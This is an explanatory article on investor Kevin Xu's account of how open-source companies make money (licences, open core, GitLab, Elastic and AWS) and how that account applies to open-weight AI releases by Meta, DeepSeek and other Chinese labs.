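# Kevin Xu on open-source business models and the open-weight AI debate

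## How open source makes money, according to Kevin Xu

Open-source software is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Several large companies have grown up around such software even though they give the code away. More recently, some AI developers have begun to publish their models for anyone to download. This has revived the old question of how developers make money from what they give away, and raised a new one about whether governments should allow such releases. Kevin Xu, an investor and newsletter writer, has written about both questions. His views on AI models build on an account of the software business that he developed between 2019 and 2021.

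Xu writes Interconnected, a weekly newsletter in English and Chinese on technology, business and government. (The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes the similarly named Interconnects.) He worked in the White House and the Commerce Department under President Obama, and later ran global strategy and operations at PingCAP, the company behind the open-source database TiDB. He then moved to OSS Capital, a venture firm that invests in open-source start-ups, where he wrote guides for founders, including *Open Source Creator Series, Part 6* (2020), which borrows its measures of community growth from political campaigns. In 2021 he joined GitHub, Microsoft's platform for hosting code, and in 2023 he left to start a hedge fund, Interconnected Capital.

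The fund has owned shares in companies that Xu writes about. In Interconnected's *Q1 2024 Inner Scorecard* (2024), he named GitLab, a rival of GitHub, as a top holding and the oldest in the portfolio. At the start of 2025, according to Xu's *2024 Annual Letter* (2025), the fund held both GitLab and Elastic, the two companies whose histories matter most to his account of open source. It had sold both by 30 June 2026. Interconnected Capital's *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) instead lists chip and hardware companies and Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. Xu adds that he does not invest in the companies that make AI models.

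### Licences and the meaning of "distribution"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the definition of an open-source licence that most of the industry accepts. Licences that meet it place different obligations on users, and much of the difference depends on the term "distribution". Xu, summarising a talk by the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker, explained that distribution means transferring a copy of the software to another person, which commonly triggers a licence's obligations. The US Copyright Act does not define the term, so lawyers have to interpret borderline cases.

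A company that runs a program on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet does not distribute copies of it. Under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux operating system, anyone who distributes a modified kernel must make the changes available on the same terms, as RedMonk's *OSS* (2025) explains, but anyone who only hosts applications on that kernel need not. The Affero version (AGPL) extends the requirement to modified programs that people use over a network. The database company MongoDB went further in 2018 with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL).

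| Licence | Duty when handing out a modified copy | Duty when selling access over the internet | Meets the OSI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Keep the copyright and licence notices | None | Yes |
| GPL | Share the changed code on the same terms | None | Yes |
| AGPL | Share the changed code on the same terms | Share the changed code | Yes |
| SSPL | Share the changed code on the same terms | Share that code and the code of everything used to run the service, including monitoring, backup and hosting software | No |

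RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, considers the SSPL's last requirement nearly impossible to meet in practice. "Source-available" software, like MongoDB's, has code that anyone can read but a licence that doesn't meet the OSI's definition of open source.

AI models don't fit these categories well. A model's abilities depend mostly on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the weights usually come without the training data or the full training code. Users can train the model further, but they can't see how the developer made it or recreate it from scratch, both of which a programmer can do with a program's source code. A closed model can be used only through its owner's service or that of a licensed partner. Xu's July 2026 Interconnected Capital letter uses "open source AI" and "open weight" for the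 same group of models.

### Projects and products

In a 2020 post on Interconnected, Xu called open source a "paradigm", meaning a method of innovation and large-scale collaboration, a channel for spreading technology, a means of learning and a view of the world. He said it is neither a product that a company can sell nor a business model. Founders confuse the three, he argued, because they find it hard to see why a paid product should differ from a free project that many people already use, so they wait in vain for the project's popularity to turn into revenue.

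The glossary that Xu published with his colleagues at OSS Capital in 2019 makes the same distinction. A "project" is technology that people develop in the open and can use on its own. A "product" is separate, commercially licensed technology that a company builds on top of the project. The "open core" business model combines the two, with an open-source base and paid additions under a closed licence.

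Usage still matters in Xu's account because a company can later sell to its users. Anyone with an internet connection can download an open project, so it has a worldwide audience from its first day, and developers who learn a tool by reading its code come to trust it. In the 2020 post, Xu wrote that customers pay for the API (application programming interface), the set of commands through which one program uses another, which is typically sold as a service with a charge for each use. He concluded that a start-up could therefore publish the underlying code without reducing its commercial potential, and should ask "why not?" rather than "why?".

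In a later post on Interconnected, from around early 2021, Xu discusses what a founder should build. As a boy, he repeatedly took apart the PC in his grandfather's pharmaceutical laboratory in Shenyang to add memory, a graphics card and a fan, which was cheap and which he enjoyed. When his time became more valuable, he bought a MacBook, and when that wore out he bought another. Xu uses the example to distinguish an open-source project's users, who are like him with the PC, from its customers, who pay to save time and trouble as he did with the MacBook.

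Xu sees two ways to turn free open-source code into a product people will pay for. One is to sell a packaged experience. The founder, who often wrote the project, decides how customers should use it and builds those decisions into the product, so customers don't have to work out the right resources and workflows themselves. This involves more than tidying the interface or hosting the software. It also requires a change of habit, because the same founder does better to hold few opinions when running the open-source community. Xu expects packaging to appeal to start-ups and to small teams inside large companies, which may have some money but are always short of time. He cites two chief executives, Dave McJannet of HashiCorp and Peter Reinhardt of Segment, who both called packaging a crucial step.

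The other way to make money is to meet buyer-specific needs, often with closed-source features. Xu argues that what a company can charge depends much more on how much the buyer values a feature than on what it cost to build, so a feature that took great effort may sell for little. A multinational has complex needs and a large budget, while a neighbourhood bakery has little money but decides quickly. If a founder offers neither packaging nor such features, customers can "just tinker on their own, for free".

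MongoDB sold enterprise tools and a hosted service, which fit Xu's two models, but Stratechery's *AWS, MongoDB, and the Economic Realities of Open Source* also lists legal certainty, since paying customers got the software free of the AGPL's obligations. Xu's scheme leaves out this income, which depends on the licence. A company that publishes under a permissive licence has no such exemption to sell.

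### Thirty minutes to usefulness

Xu proposes that makers of a young product track a single number, "time-to-usefulness", to tell whether they are on the right track. It measures how long it takes before a user can do something technical that they could not do before, which should be no more than 30 minutes. Xu earlier called it "time-to-value" but dropped that name because "value" had become too vague.

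Xu's example of a distributed database shows why the definition matters so much. Such a database keeps copies of its data on several servers so that it can still answer queries when one fails. In a common design, a majority of the copies must agree on each change, so a database with three copies can survive the loss of one server, and one with five can survive the loss of two. A newcomer might install the software in five minutes and run a first query in ten, but this isn't yet useful in Xu's sense, because an ordinary database on a single machine can also answer a query. The newcomer reaches that point after starting several copies of the database, loading some data, shutting one copy down on purpose and seeing the queries still succeed. Xu had recommended much the same exercise in a guide to writing documentation, and wanted it to run on one laptop, for a reader who knew almost nothing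 about the project.

That guide was about the free project, while the later post applies the same 30-minute limit to the paid product. A short time-to-usefulness therefore helps people adopt the software whether or not they ever pay for it. Xu offers no data for the 30-minute figure, only the observation that business customers have come to expect the ease of consumer technology, so it is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb.

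### GitLab

Xu's fullest example is GitLab. Programmers use a free tool called Git to track changes to code, and GitHub, founded in 2008, became known for hosting Git on the web. Some developers objected to GitHub's own software being closed, and in 2011 they created GitLab as an open-source alternative. GitLab became a company in 2014. According to Xu's September 2024 account on Interconnected, it struggled to make money and tried nearly every business model before settling on "buyer-based open core", which sets whether a feature is free by who is likely to buy it. Features that individual programmers want stay in the free version, and those that managers and executives want go into the paid ones.

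GitLab joins many separate tools for storing, testing, securing and deploying code into one platform, which Xu describes as "open source glue". Large enterprises with limited technical expertise would rather pay for that platform than combine the tools themselves. This approach involves both packaging and selling to a specific type of buyer, and Xu called it a key reason for GitLab's gross margin of 91%.

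Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product. The 91% matches the adjusted (non-GAAP) figure that GitLab (2025) gives for the autumn quarter of 2024; under standard accounting rules the margin was 89%. By the quarter that ended on 31 July 2026, the adjusted margin had fallen to 86% and the standard one to 84%, according to Pulse 2.0's *GitLab*.

These margins are still very high, but they are weaker evidence for the glue theory than Xu suggests. Closed-source companies also report high gross margins, because software costs little to copy, and gross margin leaves out most of what GitLab spends on research and sales. The company made an operating loss of $56.9 million on revenue of $286.3 million in that quarter. The growth in large customers, whom the model is meant to attract, is better evidence for Xu's account. Revenue grew by 21%, and the number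 of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to GitLab rose by 17% to 1,571, while the number worth more than $5,000 rose by only 8%.

### When a cloud company sells the same software

The comparison of the PC and the MacBook includes only the tinkerer and Apple, but a permissive licence also lets a much bigger manufacturer take the same parts for free and sell its own finished machine. Cloud companies, which rent out servers and software over the internet, can do this with open-source software. GitHub's *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?* points out that they also reach the customer first, which leaves the original developer fewer chances to turn users into buyers.

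Elastic is the best-known case. Its founder, Shay Banon, released the search engine Elasticsearch in 2010, and the company published it under the Apache 2.0 licence. In 2015 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, began selling it as Amazon Elasticsearch Service. Elastic had its own hosted service and closed features, and more than 90% of new downloads included those features, according to its January 2021 post *Doubling down on open, Part II*. The post announced that new versions would come under the SSPL or Elastic's own licence instead of Apache 2.0. The company argued that cloud providers that sold the software without contributing back were diverting money that would have paid for its development.

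Banon also accused AWS, in Elastic's *Amazon*, of infringing the Elasticsearch trademark, letting customers believe that the two companies ran the service together, and taking "inspiration" from Elastic's closed features. The OSI objected that the SSPL was not an open-source licence. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell criticised that intervention as unsuccessful in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (2021). Nobody can withdraw the Apache licence from code already published under it, so AWS announced in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it would maintain its own version, or fork, which became OpenSearch that April.

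Elastic and Amazon settled the trademark suit in February 2022. In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a license option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. Banon, writing for Elastic, said that the detour had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its fork and most of the confusion in the market had gone. His claim was about names and brands, and he gave no figure for sales won back. The detour also left Elastic with a permanent, well-funded competitor that had started from Elastic's own code.

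RedMonk, which has both AWS and MongoDB as customers, thinks the AGPL deters the big clouds, many of which forbid its use internally. Its evidence is DocumentDB, an AWS service that imitates MongoDB's API without using MongoDB's code. AWS released it in January 2019, too soon after MongoDB's switch to the SSPL in October 2018 to be a response to it, so the AGPL must already have kept AWS away from the code. It didn't stop AWS from offering a competing product, though. This is a problem for Xu's advice that start-ups publish their code and sell the API, because a rival can imitate the API too. In the 2020 post, Xu worried that Oracle might win its copyright suit against Google over the Java APIs, and that less sharing would follow. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021, which made it safer for rivals to copy APIs.

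Xu's two routes therefore differ in how well they protect a business against a cloud company. AWS can most easily reproduce a hosted, ready-to-use version of a permissively licensed project. Closed features are harder to reproduce because AWS has to write its own, though Banon's complaint suggests that it will. Good packaging was not enough for HashiCorp, one of Xu's models of it. In August 2023 it replaced its open-source licence with one that bars competitors from hosting its products, and complained of vendors who exploited open source without contributing much in return. Two months later, The Stack's *HashiCorp CEO predicts OSS-free Silicon Valley unless the open source model evolves* reported McJannet's prediction that there would be "no more open source companies in Silicon Valley" unless the model changed.

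By contrast, PingCAP co-founder Ed Huang has promised to keep TiDB under Apache 2.0. He argues that licence changes break developers' trust and split communities into rival forks, and says the company's cloud business and large customers make it possible to keep the promise. So a company can survive with a permissive licence, at least when AWS has not chosen to sell its software.

Xu, Huang's former colleague, has said little about the problem and may not share Huang's position. The post on packaging does not mention cloud companies as competitors, and no title in Interconnected's *Archive* between February 2024 and June 2026 is about a change of software licence. In his 2019 glossary, Xu defined source-available software and used MongoDB under the SSPL as the example. But a year later, in the post that urged start-ups to ask "why not?", he named MongoDB as a company that open-sources its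 code.

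## Why Meta gave Llama away, and on what terms

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Unlike the founders Xu advised, Meta didn't need income from the software it published, because it earns almost all its money from advertising. Xu first saw the release as a shrewd attempt to win back some public trust. In June 2023 he suggested on Interconnected that Meta might have a more ambitious goal, to commoditise AI models by making them so widely available and interchangeable that no seller could charge much above cost. Google and OpenAI would then lose their moat, the advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits.

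### "Open source as defense"

Xu argued that Meta had little to lose by releasing its model for free because, unlike its rivals, it did not sell access to models. A good free model would also weaken those rivals by lowering the price they could charge. Xu thought even the third or fourth best model would speed up this fall in prices if developers liked it. He called the strategy "open source as defense" and gave three precedents, all of which the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had recently discussed on a podcast.

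In 2009 Facebook was growing so fast that its engineers redesigned every part of the data centre, including the servers, racks and power supplies. Google kept such designs secret, but Facebook published them, and they became the basis of the Open Compute Project. Suppliers who wanted Facebook's business had to make their equipment compatible with the published design, so they could no longer use proprietary technology to make Facebook accept their prices.

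Google used the same approach against two stronger competitors. In 2014 it released Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers, to gain a foothold in a cloud market that AWS dominated. Kubernetes became so popular that AWS had to support it. Google also released Android, which let Samsung, Xiaomi and other manufacturers compete with Apple's iPhone. Xu admits that people can dispute how open Android is today.

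Xu thought including LLaMA in this list was speculative until Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the Open Compute Project on Lex Fridman's podcast while explaining why Meta released its models.

Xu argued that publishing the data-centre designs would have backfired if Facebook had gone on to sell cloud services as AWS does, because it would have been giving away its own product. Facebook came close to entering that business. In 2013 it bought Parse, a start-up that could have become the core of a cloud business, but it then found its profits in mobile advertising, and Parse closed in 2017.

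The case of Kubernetes suggests that this condition is too strict. Google was selling cloud computing when it released the software, and the release helped Google. The company gave away the tool for managing programs and charged for the servers that ran them. A company can therefore sell something that customers use with the free layer, as long as it doesn't depend on selling the layer itself.

The Open Compute Project is also an imperfect analogy for Llama. Facebook bought many servers, so cheaper servers saved it money directly. Meta was not a big customer for other companies' models, so it would gain from cheaper models mostly indirectly, for instance because its rivals would have less to spend on products that compete for its users. Xu doesn't spell out this indirect benefit.

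He was also more cautious about the outcome than the word "moatless" suggests. He wrote that Kubernetes had only "somewhat" eroded AWS's position, and that both AWS and Apple's iOS were doing fine. He expected OpenAI to do fine as well, even if it kept its best models closed.

### How a free model limits prices

Xu gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how the mechanism works. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and a buyer would pay $3 more for the closed model's better quality. The closed seller can then charge this buyer at most $4, because above that price the open model is the better deal. This limit is the same however much the closed model cost to train. If the seller also spends $2 per million tokens on running its model, it has at most $2 left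 for training.

The limit depends on the gap in quality. If the closed model's advantage shrinks to $1, its owner can charge at most $2, which just covers the running cost. If the closed lab improves its model faster and the advantage grows to $9, the limit rises to $10, even though the free model is still available. The limit also varies by buyer, since a law firm may value the extra quality far more than a student does. A closed lab can therefore lose the students and still charge the law firm a high price.

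A new free model also has to improve on the existing free ones to make any difference. A "third or fourth best" model is good enough for Xu's purpose only if the better ones are closed.

### Llama's licence

A free model can lower prices only if businesses are allowed to use it. Meta licensed the first LLaMA for research only, so no company could legally replace a paid model with it. Xu predicted that the erosion would accelerate if Meta permitted commercial use of the next version. Meta did so a month later with Llama 2, but under its own licence rather than a standard one.

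| Model | Licence | Commercial use | Training other models on its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (February 2023) | Meta's research licence | No | For research at most |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Meta's community licence | Yes, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Only to improve Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Meta's community licence, revised | Yes, with the same limit | Yes, but the name of any model released this way must begin with "Llama" |
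| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | MIT | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes |

The 700 million limit applies to a company's users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes it later can keep using that version. In practice, the limit affects Meta's largest competitors and few others. A company the size of Google can't build on Llama without Meta's permission, whereas AWS didn't need Elastic's permission to sell Elasticsearch.

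The rule about output concerns distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Restricting distillation protected Meta's work but made Llama 2 less useful to anyone else trying to catch up with OpenAI. Llama 3.1 allowed distillation, so it fit the strategy Xu had described better, and the naming rule gave Meta some publicity in return. *Llama 3.1 and Its Geopolitical Implications* (Xu, 2024) has the new permission at the start of its subtitle.

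Llama's terms were still stricter than those of its newer competitors. In mid-2025, Xu observed in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that most of the best Chinese models used the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, "not corporate licenses like Meta's Llama". Company lawyers already know those two licences from ordinary software, but they have to study Llama's separately, along with Meta's list of forbidden uses.

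### Open weights and open source

Many people object to calling Llama "open source", partly because of its licence. The Open Source Initiative's definition bars licences from discriminating against any group of users or field of activity. Meta's licence does both by restricting large companies and forbidding certain uses.

Other objections apply to open-weight models under any licence. In August 2026 Meta released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Saini (2026) reports in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, welcomed this as a true open-source licence. But she said the model itself was not fully open source, because Meta had published only the weights.

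James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing only a model's weights "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he explains that outsiders with only the weights can't examine how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly the data represent different populations. His institute wants developers to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires them to release the code, the tools, and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough for others to audit.

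Xu recognises these degrees of openness. Writing on Interconnected in January 2026, he cited a ranking of the most open models, compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The top three were Nemotron 3 from the chip company Nvidia, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute and K2-V2 from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Xu wrote that DeepSeek was no longer the most open lab, because it had never published its datasets or its main training code.

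"Open source as defense" doesn't require much openness. A customer who wants a cheaper alternative to OpenAI only needs to run the model, and the weights are enough for that. Meta can therefore put pressure on rivals' prices while keeping its data and training code secret, which makes its methods harder to copy. Xu also argued that open source leads to faster improvement and more secure software, but this argument applies less well to Llama than to Meta's earlier projects, because outside programmers can correct the code of PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for building AI models, but not the process that produced Llama.

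### Meta's changes of course

In 2024 Zuckerberg defended releasing Llama on much the same grounds as Xu. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that releasing the model "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers. But he also said that year that a big enough change in what AI can do might make it unsafe to release a model openly. On 30 July 2025 he wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

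Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without downloadable weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the existing Llama models would stay available, which left open whether Meta would make more Llama models.

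In July 2026 Meta began selling access to an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, for $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. In 2023 Xu had described Meta as a company that "doesn't plan to make a dime" from such models, and his argument depended on that. Now Meta was selling the layer it had been giving away, the situation in which he expected the strategy to backfire.

Yet within weeks Meta returned to open releases. On 10 August, Zuckerberg argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that nobody should hold a monopoly on superintelligence and that open source helps to prevent one. He promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta also planned to release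 the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it had on the market.

Meta kept this promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. By then it had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology.

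The new arrangement resembles the open-core model that Xu recommended to start-ups, with a free base and a better product for sale. The technology writer M.G. Siegler had expected something like it in August, when he predicted in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* that Meta would follow other American companies in opening models only after they had been out for a while. He also doubted that Zuckerberg would talk much about openness if Meta were in the lead. Xu had similarly read the 2023 release of LLaMA as a tacit admission that Google and OpenAI had better models.

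The licence for Muse Spark Open also reflects Meta's new position as a seller. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the commercial terms as "limited". *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) explains that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Llama's limit of 700 million users applied to companies with huge audiences, whatever they did with the model, whereas the new limit applies to companies that compete with Meta in selling access to Muse Spark. This gives Meta some control over how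 cheaply those companies can sell it.

### What happened to the closed labs

Llama gave Meta influence among developers, but Meta's rivals "captured more revenue" by selling access to closed models, as Nolan wrote in August 2026, three years after Xu's post. This is evidence against the strong version of Xu's forecast, in which closed models end up with no moat, but weaker evidence against his milder expectation that OpenAI would do fine while its advantage wore away. A lab's revenue can rise while its prices fall if customers use its models much more, and nobody can observe what the labs would have charged without Llama.

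Usage gives the milder version some support. In January 2026 Xu repeated on Interconnected a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that open models together rank second only to OpenAI in tokens generated. But Llama may have contributed little to this. Xu noted in *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* that by mid-2025 the three best open models on Artificial Analysis's index all came from Chinese companies. Llama was therefore no longer the free alternative that limited what closed labs could charge. When OpenAI published its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, Xu attributed the decision to pressure from DeepSeek.

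Zuckerberg used to write as if models were becoming interchangeable, but in the August 2026 essay he argued that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a closed lab can keep charging high prices as long as it stays slightly ahead, and a free model that is third or fourth best does it limited harm.

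Meta has also put pressure on prices with a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1. The Decoder reported that the model undercuts even Grok 4.5, the previous price leader, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic could be squeezed between rich technology companies and cheap Chinese models.

Muse Spark Open could still lower what closed labs can charge, but only for work in which it beats the other free models. In Riley's account of Meta's own test results, it beat every listed rival at using software tools, scoring 89.2 on the MCP-Atlas test. It scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind three Chinese open models led by Kimi K3 at 85.

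## Who earns money when the model is free

When competition lowers the price of models, the companies that buy them benefit first. In 2023 and 2024 Xu therefore looked for profits in the applications through which people use models and the clouds that run them. He later looked at DeepSeek, which he thought did well because it didn't need profits, and at the other Chinese labs that publish their models' weights.

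### Applications that can switch models

Writing on Interconnected in September 2024, Xu compared how GitHub and GitLab chose models for their AI coding assistants. GitHub's owner, Microsoft, held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3, and GitHub made its Copilot assistant generally available in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. GitLab had no such partner, so it picked a model for each feature. It used Google's Gemini to complete code as a programmer typed, and had just switched from Google to Anthropic's Claude for generating longer passages, even though Google's parent, Alphabet, owned 6% of GitLab. Xu called the cost of switching "surprisingly trivial".

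Neither company offered every model, though. GitHub offered none from Google or Anthropic, and GitLab had dropped support for OpenAI. Xu called this the "AI model divide" and attributed it to competition between cloud providers. Even a model that leads for only six months may attract customers to the cloud that offers it, and they find it hard to leave once they have built their systems there. Xu also cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had called models "more of a commodity" and described a copilot as the user interface for AI. Xu concluded that the value lay in the interface and cloud lock-in, not in the model.

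He expected the divide to erode, and it soon did. In October 2024 GitHub announced that Copilot users could choose models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. GitLab added OpenAI's GPT-5 to its assistant in 2025 and also lets customers connect models they host themselves, including open-weight ones.

However, the models in Xu's example were mostly closed, so competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was enough to make switching easy. Easy switching between models also does not guarantee the application a profit, because programmers can switch applications too, for example from Copilot to Cursor, a competing code editor. Xu recognised this and wrote that every coding company was still searching for an interface that users would find too hard to leave.

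Xu has since become more optimistic about the companies that make closed models. In his July 2026 letter for Interconnected Capital, he predicted that in three years Anthropic and OpenAI would be the most profitable model companies, because customers would stay with them for quality or out of habit, as iPhone owners stay with Apple. This prediction is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that models are a commodity.

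### Clouds that host other companies' models

In *Llama 2 Is China Clouds Best Friend*, published in Interconnected in August 2023, Xu argued that open-source technology is easy to customise and trust but hard to use, and that cloud companies earn money by making it easy to use. Anyone can run the free database Postgres on a laptop, but a growing business will often pay AWS to manage it. AWS had also offered Elastic's search engine as a managed service, and Llama 2 let cloud companies do the same with a language model.

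About a week after Meta released Llama 2, Alibaba's cloud unit said it was the first company in mainland China to support the model, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Brings Meta’s Next-Gen AI Model to Mainland* (2023). Baidu soon followed. Both had their own language models, but Xu thought offering a famous American one would make them more competitive abroad.

Xu also said Chinese cloud providers might be the first to pay Meta for Llama. Zuckerberg had told investors that the licence's limit of 700 million monthly users was meant for big cloud providers that resell the model, and that Meta should get "some portion of the revenue", though Meta's finance chief quickly played this down. Xu reasoned that a customer of Alibaba's cloud would probably reach 700 million users before a customer of Microsoft's did. But a customer that passed the limit after the model's release would not have owed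 Meta anything. Alibaba also had its own open model, Qwen, which it improved until it no longer needed Llama.

By 2026 American companies were earning money from Chinese models. Huxiu's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026) summarises the notes of David Cheng, an investor at the venture firm DCM who toured China's AI labs. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for AI, so the labs depend on sales abroad. But US regulation leads American customers to use Chinese models through hosts such as Fireworks, and the labs earn little from this. These hosts are better evidence for Xu's argument than Llama 2 was, because they earn money from models they did not pay to develop.

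### DeepSeek and "no business model"

A lab that gives away its model and leaves the hosting to others needs money from elsewhere. DeepSeek got it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs High Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang tried to raise venture capital in 2023, but Chinese investors turned him down as an idealist without a business plan. In January 2026 Xu wrote on Interconnected that High Flyer had made more than $700 million in profit the year before, on a return of 53%. He presumed most of the profit went into chips and researchers for DeepSeek. The lab had some income from its API but kept cutting the price.

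Xu thought DeepSeek's models were no longer the most capable, cheapest or most open of the open models. He argued that the company's one lasting advantage was having no business model and no outside investors to demand one. He inferred that this helps the lab's work in two ways. Researchers don't have to compete for chips with a product launch or a popular service, so a promising idea can get computing power on its merits. And because the company has no valuation and no valuable stock options, its staff have less reason to envy each other or rank themselves by pay.

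Both inferences are plausible, but Xu cites nobody who has worked at DeepSeek. He also mentions that Luo Fuli, one of its best-known researchers, had left to lead AI work at Xiaomi, which suggests that modest pay makes it easier for rivals to hire away a lab's researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

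Xu also doubted that good research always needs more computing power. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the lab SSI, as saying that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 chips from 2017 for any one experiment. Epoch AI uses the same example to argue nearly the opposite. It says the transformer's efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, so the labs with the most computing power benefit most from such an invention, whoever makes it. Cheng also found that China's chip shortage kept labs from trying exploratory training runs that might fail, according to Huxiu. A lab without internal competition for chips can still have too few to test its ideas.

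### DeepSeek's margins

DeepSeek's own figures cast some doubt on the phrase "no business model". In early 2025, it reported costs of about $87,000 and theoretical revenue of about $562,000 for one day of answering users' requests, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. The $475,000 difference is roughly 545% of the cost, or about 85% of revenue, which is how companies usually state gross margin.

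The revenue was theoretical because DeepSeek calculated it as if every user had paid the full price of its R1 model. Its website and app were free, and its V3 model cost less. The cost figure covered the rental value of the chips used to answer requests, but not research or training.

DeepSeek's sales have since passed the theoretical figure of $562,000 a day, or about $205 million a year. In 2026, The Information reported that the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached at least $400 million. Revenue alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek made a profit after paying for research and free users. But it clearly had something customers would pay for, so it had "no business model" only in the sense that Liang had not tried to fund the company from those sales.

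### DeepSeek takes outside money

Xu ended his January post by saying that he would love to own a share of DeepSeek, but that if it ever let in an outside investor, "what made DeepSeek DeepSeek would be ruined for good". Five months later, DeepSeek let in several outside investors. The strongest evidence is a regulatory filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary invested indirectly. The filing shows that DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Liang himself reportedly supplied some 20 billion yuan. In *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, Yang, Liu and Osawa reported that, according to three people familiar with his thinking, Anthropic's April preview of its Mythos model had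 changed his mind about outside investment.

The terms left Liang in control. Most investors put their money into a partnership he manages, and they have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights.

DeepSeek soon began a second funding round but suspended it in July, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Days earlier, remarks about US-Chinese competition had spread online, and many people attributed them to Liang. The round had gone ahead by November. Company records listed Tencent, China Mobile and the battery maker CATL among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛*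 (2026) puts the round at 100 billion yuan and Liang's remaining stake at about 75%, and cites press reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

So far DeepSeek does not look ruined. Liang told prospective investors that research would come before revenue and that the lab would keep releasing open models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) But Xu had already argued that investors eventually expect a large commercial return, even when the founder keeps control of the board. The five-year lock-up postpones that pressure, and a stock market listing would bring it forward. One of the two benefits he described is already weaker, since DeepSeek's staff can now compare its valuation with those of other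 labs.

Xu has not publicly revised his forecast. No title in Interconnected's archive up to 26 June is about the fundraising. His letter of 22 July, five days after Caixin's report, covers Chinese open models but doesn't mention the fundraising.

### Why so many Chinese labs publish their weights

Most of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors also publish their models, but few labs have a hedge fund behind them as DeepSeek does, so its finances can't explain their choice. In *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, Xu discussed three explanations from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the software company Databricks.

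Stoica's first point was expertise. By one count, 47% of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. That figure doesn't measure where they work now, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Xu added that China's factories and biotech companies employ many specialists who can define a good result in their fields. Labs need them for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

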